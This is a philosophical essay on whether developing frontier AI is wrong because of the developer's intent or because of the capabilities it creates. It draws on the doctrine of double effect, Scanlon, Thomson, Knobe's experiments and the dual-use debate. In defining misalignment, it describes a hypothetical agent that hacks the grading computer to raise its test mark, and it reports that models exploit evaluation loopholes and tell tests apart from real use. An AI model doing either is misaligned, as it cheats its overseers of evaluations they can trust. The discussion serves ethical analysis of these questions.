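# Intent to Harm or Dangerous Capability: What Makes Developing Advanced AI Wrong?

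## The question, the two positions and the terms

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies and other bodies, known as frontier developers, train these systems. Hardly any of them wants to hurt anyone, but their own tests keep finding abilities that could help others do great harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than a hundred experts, that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

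Whether those companies did anything wrong depends on what makes research wrong. Two possible answers are the researcher's aim and the danger of what the researcher creates. Physicists faced the same question over atomic fission, and biologists have faced it since the start of this century over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Much of the vocabulary comes from those debates, and the rest from moral philosophy and the law of fault.

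### The two positions

On the intent-based view, research is wrong only, or mainly, when the researcher aims at harm. The best argument for this view is that researchers control their own aims, and can answer for them, but don't control what strangers later do with their findings. If a criminal uses a published result to poison a reservoir, the wrong is his because he chose to do it. The mere possibility of abuse also can't be enough to condemn a line of research, since that standard would rule out chemistry. As Michael Selgelid observes in the opening chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), almost any knowledge or technology can serve bad purposes as well as good ones.

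In the same volume, the philosopher John Forge describes a closely related position, which he calls the standard view, that a person is responsible only for what she intends. He attributes it to the Oxford philosophers John Mackie, Peter Strawson and John Austin, and rejects it because people hold one another responsible for foreseen results all the time. Scientists under criticism have often gone further than the standard view. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) uses "scientific isolationism" for the idea that scientists may make their decisions without morally appraising the likely uses of the knowledge they produce. Someone who holds the intent-based view need not be an isolationist, because she cares a great deal whether the researcher wants a harmful use.

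On the precautionary view, a serious possibility of creating a dangerous capability is itself a reason for restraint, whatever the aim. An engineered disease can kill people even if the laboratory that made it meant well, and some harms are too large for anyone to learn from the first mistake. There may also be little anyone can do once the capability exists, since, as Forge points out, people can lock up a substance but not the knowledge of how to make it. So those who propose to run the risk should have to show that it is worth running. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* derives this burden of proof from the precautionary principle, which the German Ethics Council recommended as the main guide for dangerous biological research.

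Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, gives an unusually pure version of the precautionary view of AI, since his argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He claims that general intelligence is itself dangerous, even in a system that faithfully serves human aims, and that uncertainty about this creates a duty of caution. His evidence comes from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and already faces threats of its own making. This is thin evidence about machines, which people design and can alter.

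People who think research is wrong mainly because of its aim can still accept that gross carelessness is wrong, and nobody on the precautionary side thinks malice is acceptable. The two sides disagree about well-meaning researchers who know that the result may be dangerous.

### Intending, foreseeing and risking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts throwing a brick from a high building at a person with throwing it without checking whether anyone is below. Extending the example by one step separates all three ideas.

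Suppose a roofer throws a loose brick at a man in the street who owes him money. He intends to injure the man, whether he wants the injury for its own sake or as a way to frighten other debtors, because intention covers both ends and the means to them. Suppose instead that he only wants the brick off the roof, sees the man standing directly underneath, and lets go anyway. He foresees the injury but does not intend it, and he would be content if the man stepped aside. Or suppose he tips the brick over the edge without looking. He exposes anyone who may be below to a chance of injury, though he neither intends nor expects one. Philosophers call this risk imposition.

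T. M. Scanlon, in Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, notes that people use "intentionally" in a wide sense, for anything that a person knows she is doing, and in a narrow sense, for what she takes to count in favour of doing it. In the wide sense, the roofer hit the man intentionally, because the roofer had seen him below. The dispute about AI concerns the narrow sense, which is about a person's reason for acting.

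Someone who intends harm may be less likely to cause it than someone who doesn't. A roofer with a bad arm who throws something at a man far below may have one chance in a hundred of hitting him. A roofer who tips a barrowload of rubble onto a busy pavement without looking is almost sure to hit somebody. Most people would think worse of the first roofer but would still rather walk under his roof. Much of the argument about AI development is similar, with one side focusing on intent and the other on how likely harm is.

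The Encyclopedia gives at least five technical or semi-technical meanings of "risk". The useful one for this dispute is a possible harm considered with its probability. When nobody can estimate the probability reliably, decision theorists speak of uncertainty instead, and most of the worst outcomes from AI are in this category. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds many incidents and strong evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud. For catastrophic risks, it finds limited real-world exposure and evidence that comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement.

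### Capability, misuse and misalignment

A capability is what a system can do if someone, or the system itself, directs it to. One example is finding security flaws in software. Bengio and colleagues describe AI agents (programs that take a series of actions on their own) that can find previously unknown flaws. Google's Big Sleep agent, a tool for security researchers, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025. The capability itself has harmed no one, and in that instance it did some good.

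Misuse is harm that a person causes by using a system for a bad purpose. A thief might use the same kind of agent to look for flaws in a hospital's network, and then demand a ransom. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* extends the word to any unethical or malicious application of research, civilian or military.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not want. For example, an agent told to get a high mark on a programming test might find a flaw in the computer that does the marking, break in and change the mark, though no human involved has a bad purpose. Testers already see milder behaviour of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that models exploit loopholes in evaluations, and distinguish tests from real use, more often than they used to. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes the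 larger fear that people will create systems whose goals do not match human values, with catastrophic results. A system's propensity is how likely it is to use a capability unprompted. A locksmith, for instance, may have a burglar's capabilities without the propensity to burgle.

Research and technology that can serve both good and harmful purposes are "dual use". Douglas holds that a dual-use problem arises exactly when three conditions are met. An agent is considering a project that is likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, the knowledge could serve both morally desirable and undesirable ends, and the risk of undesirable use is high enough to make it unclear whether the agent may go ahead. The last condition excludes the most cases, since the other two hold for nearly all of science.

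Writers on dual use have mostly been concerned with misuse. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes, as typical, a definition that attributes the researcher's dilemma to "the potential actions of others", such as people who might steal dangerous germs. Misaligned AI can cause harm without anyone acting malevolently, so biologists' answers address only part of the AI problem.

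### Permissibility, blame and rules

People who argue about AI developers often treat three questions as one: whether it is permissible to develop the system, whether the developer is to blame for developing it, and whether rules should be based on aims, capabilities, precautions or results.

Whether an act is permissible is a different question from whether the person who did it deserves blame. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, a review of Scanlon's later book *Moral Dimensions*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but nobody would admire him for it. Scanlon explains the difference by distinguishing two uses of moral principles. A person deciding what to do uses them to find which considerations count for and against an act, and a critic uses them afterwards to judge how the person governed herself.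 Grover, in another review, also titled *Moral Dimensions*, summarises Scanlon's conclusion that an act's permissibility rarely depends on the agent's reasons, while its meaning does depend on them and bears on blame. The principle of double effect holds that a proportionate harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect though not as an end or a means. Its defenders reject Scanlon's claim about permissibility, but they can still grant that permissibility and blame are separate questions.

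An experiment described in Selgelid's chapter shows that research with harmless aims can produce a dangerous capability. Australian scientists inserted a gene into the mousepox virus, hoping to control mice as a pest by making them infertile. To their surprise, the altered virus killed mice, including vaccinated mice and mice with natural resistance. In 2001 they published the finding along with their materials and methods, although the same techniques might allow someone to make smallpox that resists the vaccine. A reader can think that the scientists were not to blame for the unexpected result but should have withheld the methods. The same reader may be undecided about whether journals should screen papers for such dangers, because screening also delays useful work.

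Rules are the furthest from blame, because lawmakers write them for many people at once and cannot know each person's motives. They may have good reason to attach penalties to something easier to establish. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes the case for criminal offences of strict liability, which require no proof of a guilty mind, for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole. The offences would be modelled on the law's treatment of chemical manufacture and waste disposal, and the expected benefits are greater vigilance and deterrence. A court could convict a developer under such a law even if the developer had good motives. The paper also questions the benefit, since researchers may already be trying to reach the level of safety that the threat of punishment is supposed to bring about.

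This probably explains some of the disagreement between the two camps. The intent-based view is most convincing as an account of blame, and the precautionary view as advice to rule-makers. Neither strength settles whether a particular laboratory may train a particular model.

### Why AI makes the dispute acute

Frontier developers say their aims are good, but they also publish warnings about their own models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. A company that has written one can hardly claim later that it was unaware of the danger. In the terms above, such companies knowingly impose some risk of harm without intending it.

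Nearly all AI developers pass a pure intent test, including careless ones, since a company that spends a week on safeguards may have purposes as kind as those of a company that spends a year. A strict capability test forbids anyone to build a system that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. It may be that no developer passes this test, because a model good enough to find software flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty in ordinary life. If everyone had an absolute right against any act that raised their chance of being killed, however slightly, nobody would be allowed to drive a car through an inhabited town.

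A test that passes everybody or nobody doesn't help a company decide what to do next. A determined defender of either test could accept this complaint about usefulness, since perhaps all present frontier development is wrong, or none of it is. But most people who think about the matter believe that some developers behave better than others, and they need a standard that distinguishes between them.

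### Four test cases

Four cases put the two views under pressure at different points.

- The attack laboratory builds a system in order to attack people. Both views condemn it, and by Forge's definition its work is not even dual use, because there the harmful use is always the unintended one.
- The forewarned company sells a model to ordinary customers and foresees that criminals will use it as well. It takes their money and would prefer that they went elsewhere.
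- The company with stray agents sets its systems to work on legitimate tasks, and they do harm that neither the company nor its customers wanted, as happened in several incidents of 2026.
- The defensive team builds a dangerous capability in order to study defences against it. Bengio and colleagues warn that well-intentioned research of this kind may make the risks worse. The team's aim could hardly be better, and the files on its computers might be identical to the attack laboratory's.

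## Does it matter morally what a developer intends?

If the attack laboratory does wrong and the defensive team doesn't, even though their files are identical, the obvious explanation is their different purposes. Moral philosophers have argued for centuries about whether purpose can make that difference, mostly in cases of killing in war and medicine. The argument centres on the principle of double effect.

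### Aquinas and the four conditions

Philosophers usually credit the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that Augustine had taught in the fourth century that a private person may not kill even in self-defence, because the act can come only from excessive self-love. Aquinas replied that a single act can have two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention". A man who fights off an attacker may intend only to save his own life, even if the attacker dies. But Aquinas added that if the man uses more violence than he needs, he acts unlawfully, even if his purpose is good.

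Later Catholic writers turned this into a set of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that she expects to have both a good and a bad effect if all four of these hold:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. She intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. She has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

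The standard illustration is a pair of bomber pilots, and McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, makes them as alike as possible. Both fight on the just side of a war, and both bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital, destroying the two buildings together. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility to gain a decisive advantage, and he foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy government into surrender. He bombs the facility only because that will cause an explosion large enough to demolish the hospital.

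Bombing a military target is an acceptable kind of act in a just war, so this doesn't distinguish the two pilots. The tactical bomber doesn't intend the deaths, and they don't contribute to his military advantage. He may go ahead if that advantage is serious enough to justify allowing the children to die, which it may well not be. The terror bomber's act is impermissible before we even consider the advantage, because he uses the deaths as his means. Traditional Catholic teaching prohibits this absolutely, whatever the military gain.

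To tell the two apart, suppose the staff had evacuated the hospital overnight. The tactical bomber would be relieved, and his raid would still succeed, but the terror bomber's raid would fail.

### Why a good aim is never enough

The principle of double effect does not make harm acceptable just because nobody wanted it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of a painkiller to a patient with kidney stones may want only to stop the pain, and may sincerely regret the death. He has still done something terrible, because kidney stones can be treated without killing the patient.

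The requirement of proportion rules this out, and it involves more than comparing totals. Peter Cataldo, writing on the Catholic tradition in 2022, lists five things to assess: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent it. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The just war theorist Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that agents must also accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to minimize the harm.

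The forewarned company, which expects some of its customers to be criminals, shows how these conditions apply to AI. (The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke has examined how double effect applies to dual-use research, where the harm comes through somebody else's choice.) Selling a general-purpose assistant is acceptable in itself. The company doesn't want the crimes, and its honest customers would benefit even if no criminals used the product. It still has to show that those benefits are serious enough to justify the expected harm, and that it looked for ways to reduce that harm. Suppose another month of work on safeguards would have blocked most of the misuse, but the company skipped it to launch before a rival. Its aims were innocent, but it fails the test because it should have been willing to give up its head start.

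The pure intent-based view counts fewer things as wrong than double effect does, even though double effect is the best-known philosophical source for the idea that intention matters. On the pure view, a good aim is enough to clear the developer, while double effect also requires that the harm not be out of proportion to the good. So a company that answers its critics by saying that it means well can't cite Aquinas in support.

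Philosophers dispute how to judge proportion. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, rejects the common reading on which the good effects must simply outweigh the bad ones. Her example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. If the one is the bystander's eight-year-old daughter and the five are escaped murderers, the choice is no longer a simple matter of comparing five deaths with one. Moschella also holds that morality forbids arbitrarily putting the good of one group above the good of another. This matters for AI because the people who pay for a model may not be the people its criminal users rob, and a developer that adds up everyone's gains and losses would miss that difference.

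Critics argue that if the main task is deciding which benefits justify which harms, then the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm adds little, and the principle only labels conclusions that people have reached on other grounds. This criticism has some force in the kidney stone case, where the answer depends entirely on proportion. It has less force in the case of the terror bomber, since a reader may condemn him without first asking how much his raid would achieve.

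### The case for giving intention weight

Elizabeth Anscombe, one of the principle's best-known modern defenders, thought we need the distinction to say what murder is. In a passage reproduced in *Intention and Wrongdoing* (Cambridge University Press, 2022), she allows that killing innocent people is "not necessarily murder", even when the killer knows as a statistical certainty that his action will involve it. She was writing about war, but the point applies widely. Engineers who build a motorway can predict roughly how many people will die on it each year. Without a distinction between aiming at deaths and expecting them, it is hard to explain how the engineers differ morally from a poisoner who kills as many people. A company with hundreds of millions of users can make similar predictions about its product.

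According to *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* in First Things, Anscombe thought the principle of double effect was crucial but easy to abuse, and she blamed "double-think" about it for Catholics' lack of concern over the killing of innocent people in war.

Warren Quinn argued in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) that the wrong lies in how the agent treats the victim. Someone who harms people by making use of them presumes, offensively, that they are available for his purposes. The terror bomber makes use of the children, whereas the tactical bomber would fly the same mission if they had never been born. Quinn's version also covers agents who don't want any harm but deliberately involve people in a scheme and harm them by doing so. He thought that using people in this way needs a larger benefit to justify it, but that a large enough benefit might do so.

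His account fits some conduct by technology companies better than the traditional principle does. Suppose a company secretly gives a manipulative chatbot to a million users to measure how far it can change their opinions. The company wants the measurements and does not aim to harm anyone. But it has used these people as instruments, and they could reasonably object to that even if most of them came away unharmed.

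Moschella defends the distinction as part of a larger theory, the "new natural law" tradition, on which certain basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship give people their ultimate reasons for acting. She defines intention narrowly, as whatever is in the plan a person adopts, including the end and every step she takes to be necessary for reaching it. She gives intention special weight partly because a person's choices shape her character in a way that the side effects she accepts do not. Setting out to kill makes a man a killer in a way that defending himself need not. She also argues that people choose their plans but can't fully control what follows from them. Finally, she argues that nobody could obey an absolute rule against all damaging side effects. Her example is turning down dinner with friends to finish a paper, which does some damage to the friendships.

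The last argument shows that absolute prohibitions can't cover every foreseen harm, but not that a serious foreseen harm is less wrong than an intended one. The argument from control is weaker for a company than for a private person, because a developer can test a model, restrict who may use it, and withdraw access if it hosts the model itself. The argument from character is probably the most persuasive, but it concerns what kind of person someone becomes, which leads directly to the main objection.

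### Thomson and Scanlon's objection

Suppose one of the two bomber pilots telephones for advice, and the adviser doesn't know which one is calling. Double effect seems to imply that the adviser should say it depends on what the pilot would intend. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in a passage that McMahan quotes, calls this reply "a queer performance". She thinks a pilot who wants to know whether he may drop his bombs should look at the target, the hospital and the likely effect on the war, and that it is absurd for him to examine his own intention instead.

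Thomson makes the same point about medicine. A dying patient in great pain asks for the only drug that will help, which will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death. Her attitude is a serious moral fault, but in Thomson's view she may still give the drug, because otherwise the patient would have to suffer until a kinder doctor came on duty.

T. M. Scanlon accepts most of this, and in Scanlon and Dancy he explains why terror bombing is wrong without appealing to intention. In war, people may use deadly force that would normally be forbidden, but only when a military objective justifies it, when they take enough care to spare civilians, and when the expected civilian deaths are in proportion to the objective. Civilians are not a military objective, even if killing them would shorten the war, so a raid on civilians alone has no justification. A raid on a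 munitions factory that also demoralises the public is permissible exactly when it would be permissible without that effect, whether or not the pilot hopes for it.

For AI, this means that if two companies release equally capable models with equal safeguards, either both releases are permissible or neither is, even if one founder hopes to cure cancer and the other hopes to humiliate a former business partner. Most people would admire only the first founder, but a regulator who has found the models equally safe has no reason to approve one and hold back the other. On this account, a developer should consider what the model can do, who will have access to it, how well the safeguards work, and what good it will do. Much the same facts matter on the precautionary view.

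Scanlon does allow that intentions can matter morally when people deal with each other on an understanding about what those intentions are. His examples include a woman who lets a close friend describe his election campaign plans while she secretly means to run against him, and a man who listens to someone's troubles because he wants to turn them into a comic novel. In both cases, the listener does wrong by letting the speaker continue under a false impression. Similarly, if a company means to use what someone tells its chatbot about her divorce to decide which loans to offer her, it wrongs her by letting her go on, whether or not it ever makes an offer. A laboratory also does wrong if it wins staff, donations or public trust by promising to put safety first without intending to.

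### Replies to the objection

McMahan thinks Thomson misdescribes how people use the principle of double effect. Someone who wants to act rightly usually has no settled intention to inspect until she has decided what she may do. The terror bomber, by contrast, already has his reason, and he may want to know whether he can permissibly drop his bombs for that reason. Thomson agrees that frightening a government cannot justify killing children. So, McMahan argues, the defender of double effect can tell the bomber no without asking him to examine his intentions.

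Frances Kamm makes the objection by considering the victims. They will die in either raid, and she believes they have no right that the pilot refrain merely because his reason is a bad one. McMahan answers with an example he calls the Altruistic Killer. A woman is about to murder an innocent man. A bystander could stop her only by shooting her, and the gun's recoil would break several of his bones, so he is permitted to stand aside. But the bystander is generous, and he realises that the man's organs could save several lives if the killer didn't damage them. He therefore shoots the innocent man himself, accepting the broken bones. The victim is no worse off, since he was going to die at about the same time anyway, but most people will still think the killing wrong.

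If they are right, a fact about the agent (that he killed the man rather than let him die) can make an act impermissible even when the victim loses nothing by it. Thomson and Kamm both think the difference between killing and letting die often matters, so they can't easily dismiss intention on the ground that it is only a fact about the agent. The example removes one reason for thinking that intention couldn't matter, but it doesn't prove that intention does matter, since killing and intending are different.

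Other defenders reformulate the principle. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, relies on a distinction between types of act and particular acts to argue that Thomson's objection rests on a misunderstanding of how intention enters into the principle. One way to develop the idea is to say that the principle is about which kinds of action, such as destroying a factory or terrorising a population, can be justified, and not about an individual pilot's state of mind.

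*Double-effect Reasoning Defended* answers Scanlon's complaint that a believer in double effect must tell a badly motivated person not to do her duty. The believer can instead tell her to do it for a better reason. Wołk points out that Scanlon's target is an absolutist version of the principle, on which permissibility depends solely on the agent's intention. Some defenders hold a milder version, on which intending a bad result usually makes the case against an act stronger than merely foreseeing it would, but doesn't always decide whether the act is permissible.

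In *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, Nye separates the claim that harm is harder to justify as a means than as a side effect from the usual, subjective reading of it, on which moral reasons depend on what the agent intends. The claim can survive without that reading if "means" describes how the harm actually contributes to the good result. In an extortion scheme, for example, the victims' fear produces the money, whatever the extortionist feels about it. This reading suits companies because outsiders can study how a business makes its money more easily than they can discover its founder's feelings.

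None of these replies has restored the old consensus. McMahan wrote in 2009 that criticism had probably made double effect a minority position among moral philosophers. He also thinks that its opponents need a better explanation of why terrorism is generally wrong when war sometimes isn't. Scanlon tries to give one in his account of military objectives.

### How finely to separate aims from side effects

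Even people who accept that intention matters have trouble saying what a person intends. The terror bomber might say that he needed only pictures of a ruined hospital on the evening news, not any deaths. He would be glad to learn that the children had survived, as long as the government didn't find out until after it surrendered. If this defense works, almost nobody ever intends harm, because a clever enough description of a plan can leave out any death. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. *Quinn on Double Effect*, by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, opens its discussion of the problem with a saying from the Talmud that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

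Moschella's narrow definition of intention makes the problem worse. On her account, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends intends to absorb the blast with his body, and his death is an unintended side effect, even though the two are practically inseparable. This account is attractive when applied to a hero, but much less so if someone else pushes him onto the grenade, because that person could also call the death a side effect. Shelly Kagan, who raised the case, thinks everyone would say that the harm to the soldier was intended.

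Quinn's version of double effect explains why the push is wrong, since the person who pushes involves the soldier in a scheme that harms him. But the volunteer also involves himself in such a scheme, as do a surgeon and a patient who agree to a dangerous operation. Quinn's followers therefore still need to explain why those acts are permissible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that double effect can do so.

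Developers can exploit a loose definition of intent. A company that tunes a companion app to keep lonely people talking for as many hours as possible might say that it intends engagement, and that the users' loss of other friendships is a side effect. A critic might also use the term too loosely and say that anyone who trains a model to break into computers intends break-ins, which would condemn defensive teams along with attackers. A better test is whether the developer's plan would fail if the harm never happened. A defensive team's plan would still succeed if nobody were ever hurt. The companion app is a harder case. If users could keep their friends and still talk to the app for the planned number of hours, the lost friendships are a side effect. But if they don't have enough time for both, the company's plan requires them to give something up, and it can hardly call that loss a side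 effect.

The defensive team doesn't escape criticism completely, because it builds the dangerous capability on purpose, in order to study it, and so can't call the danger an unfortunate by-product. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a surgeon who performs a risky operation is in much the same position. She doesn't intend the patient's death, but she does intend to expose him to a chance of it, because that is what the operation is. Her justification is that he would be more likely to die without it. The defensive team needs the same kind of justification in addition to its good aim.

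### How people decide what was intentional

Philosophers on both sides usually assume that people first work out what someone intended and then use the answer to judge the act. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, found evidence that the judgement can come first. He randomly gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The other story was the same except that the programme helped the environment.

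Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said he had not helped it intentionally. His knowledge, indifference and reason for acting were the same in both cases.

Knobe then repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story, in case the result depended on how people think about corporations. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill orders his squad there. In one version he knows the move will put the soldiers in the line of fire, and in the other he knows it will take them out of it. 77% said he put the soldiers in danger intentionally, while 70% said he did not rescue them intentionally. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the characters an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good. The more blame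 or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

Scanlon's wide sense of "intentionally", which covers anything a person knows he is doing, doesn't explain these answers. The chairman who helped the environment also knew he was doing so, yet most people denied that he helped it intentionally. Knobe suggests that the asymmetry may come from people being readier to blame than to praise. He doesn't claim that ordinary usage settles what intention is, and his samples were small and came from one city.

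If the result holds more generally, it is a problem for the intent-based view, which is supposed to tell people whether research is wrong by first establishing what the researcher aimed at. If people call a harm intentional partly because they already disapprove of it, they will tend to end up with the opinion they started with. When angry members of the public say that a company deliberately endangered them, they may be expressing blame rather than describing its plans. The law avoids some of this confusion by separating grades of fault, so a court can condemn indifference without calling it intention.

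Knobe's chairman is also unlike most AI developers, who say publicly that they worry about the harm. Neither of Knobe's stories includes someone who worries about the harm and goes ahead anyway, so they can't show whether ordinary people would call that harm intentional.

### Whose intention counts in a company

Unlike a single pilot, a company is made up of founders, directors, staff and investors, who may want different things from the same product. A founder may hope to cure diseases, while a pension fund that owns shares wants a return and an engineer likes hard problems. These motives don't add up to anything that could sensibly be called the company's intention.

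Moschella's idea of an adopted plan is more useful here, although she applies it to individuals. A company adopts plans through its own procedures, and its budgets, sales targets and product specifications usually record what it aims to achieve and which steps it is relying on. Its intentions can therefore differ from what anyone in it privately wants. An engineer who secretly hopes the product will hurt people doesn't make the company malicious, and a company can intend harm that most of its employees know nothing about and would hate.

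Suppose a company sells voice-imitation software, and its forecasts depend on getting 40% of its revenue from people who use it to impersonate the relatives of elderly victims. None of the directors enjoys fraud, but the company would miss its targets if the fraud stopped, so it is counting on the fraud much as a terror bomber counts on civilian deaths. A company that was warned of such fraud is different if it could still meet its forecasts without any criminal customers.

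This also partly weakens Thomson's objection. A director who asks what a project is for before voting on it is asking about a document in front of her, not examining her own intentions, and the answer will help her predict what the company will do next. Intentions count as evidence in this way even on Scanlon's view, because someone deciding whether to fund a laboratory needs to know how it will use what it builds.

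Plans are still an imperfect guide. Managers who expect a lawsuit can keep the worst assumptions out of the documents, and a sales team may deliberately avoid asking what the safety team knows. Plans also change. A company can outlast its founders, and a model that one management trained in good faith may end up with another that has different plans. The model will have the same capabilities, but people will no longer be able to rely on the first management's good intentions.

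### People who would welcome being replaced by AI

Some people in the AI industry don't think that human extinction would necessarily be bad. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an opinion essay, calls the belief that AI systems should replace humans "successionism" and describes two ways people arrive at it. So-called accelerationists want as much intelligence, complexity and energy use in the universe as possible, and regard more intelligent machines as humanity's rightful heirs. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems turned out to be capable of far more happiness than people, total utilitarians could favour giving them everything.

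The essay quotes Rich Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, as saying of human extinction that "I think it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back. Larry Page, the former chief executive of Google, reportedly argued to Elon Musk that AI should replace humans. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals accept extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10% are comfortable with it because they think AI will be morally superior. The essay doesn't explain how he reached these estimates.

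A developer who builds a system to end humanity intends the worst possible harm and does wrong on every view in this debate. The intent test has more trouble with a utilitarian developer who wants a universe full of happy machines and expects it to leave no room for people. On Moschella's narrow definition, human extinction isn't part of that plan, because the plan would work just as well if people could somehow survive without using any resources. Extinction is then a side effect, and whether the developer acts wrongly depends on whether it is proportionate. The utilitarian would judge that it is, since the happiness of countless machines would exceed that of a few billion people.

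Double effect can condemn this plan only if proportionality means something other than producing a larger total of good. Moschella thinks it does, because basic goods have no common measure and arbitrary preference for one group is forbidden. A utilitarian will object that favouring humans is the arbitrary preference and that utilitarianism is the impartial view. Scanlon's own moral theory gives a more direct answer, because it asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the act. People whom a developer proposes to replace without their consent have about as good a reason to reject it as anyone could have. Neither Moschella's argument nor Scanlon's depends on what the developer intends.

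Some people would welcome the outcome without trying to bring it about. A nephew can look forward to inheriting his uncle's money without planning to kill him, and an engineer can believe that machines should succeed humanity while she works on a spreadsheet assistant. Her belief doesn't make it wrong to build the assistant, but it does give her colleagues reason to wonder whether she would report a dangerous fault in a more powerful system, since she would have less reason to do so than they would. This is the essay's main concern. It calls the influence of utilitarianism in AI companies an "insider threat" and suggests that the government might eventually block such people's influence.

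The evidence for acting on that fear is weak. Much of the essay's case against particular companies rests on who has worked with, lived with or married people in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement it describes as aligned with utilitarianism. It concedes that perhaps none of those it names would endorse extinction. A rule against beliefs would also be easy to evade, because people can keep quiet about them. They already have a reason to, since Michael Druggan announced that he had lost his job at xAI over posts about his views on AI. Such a rule wouldn't stop a developer who loves humanity from building an uncontrollable system by mistake.

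### Where the intent test is clearest

The attack laboratory is the easiest case. Suppose it trains a system to find journalists' home addresses and direct armed drones there. The deaths are the purpose of the work, which would fail without them. Thomson and Scanlon would also condemn the work, without considering the laboratory's motives, because nothing could justify an exception to the rule against killing those people.

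Intention still adds something here, because the engineers are doing wrong even if they are so incompetent that their drones will almost certainly never fly. The roofer with the bad arm likewise does wrong when he throws a brick at a man he is unlikely to hit. A regulator who looks only at the size of the danger might reasonably turn to more urgent cases, but anyone who judges only by capability will find it hard to explain why the engineers are doing wrong.

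It is less clear whether building weapons for use against soldiers is wrong. The prohibition in the bomber cases protects innocent people, and someone who believes that a war can be just will not think every system built to attack people is wrong. The makers of a system that selects only military targets would presumably compare themselves to the tactical bomber. But the rules of customary international humanitarian law, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside his case, require more than choosing the right target. Armies must take constant care to spare civilians, warn them of attacks where circumstances permit, and move those under their control away from military objectives as far as is feasible. The four conditions include none of these duties, so an army could meet them by aiming its system only at soldiers and keeping civilian deaths in proportion to its objective,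 yet still break the law by giving no warning when it could have.

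## Responsibility for what other people do with a system

An army is responsible for what it hits when it aims a weapon, but most AI developers never aim their systems at anyone. When a thief uses a developer's chatbot to write a convincing fake letter from someone's bank, the thief chooses the victim, and the developer may learn of the theft months later or never. The forewarned company, which sells to honest customers and expects some criminals among them, is in this position. Biologists have debated the same problem for more than twenty years as the dual-use dilemma.

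### The dual-use dilemma

*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes as typical a 2007 definition of the dual-use dilemma by Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid, in which a researcher faces the dilemma because her work is dual use and other people might abuse it. She usually can't keep the good uses and remove the bad. Thomas Douglas, in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, imagines a biologist in 2030 who discovers a cheap way to make the designer viruses that doctors use against cancer. Her method needs only old laboratory machines, which both poor countries and terrorist groups have. Publishing would help both, and keeping quiet would help neither. She could publish part of the work or restrict who receives it, but an option that allows more of the good uses may also allow more of the bad ones.

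The dilemma also falls on people who control access to research but don't do any themselves. *Consent and its discontents* makes this point about UK Biobank, a store of volunteers' health data, which can prevent misuse when it decides on requests for access. An AI company that runs its own model has both roles, since it makes the system and decides who may use it.

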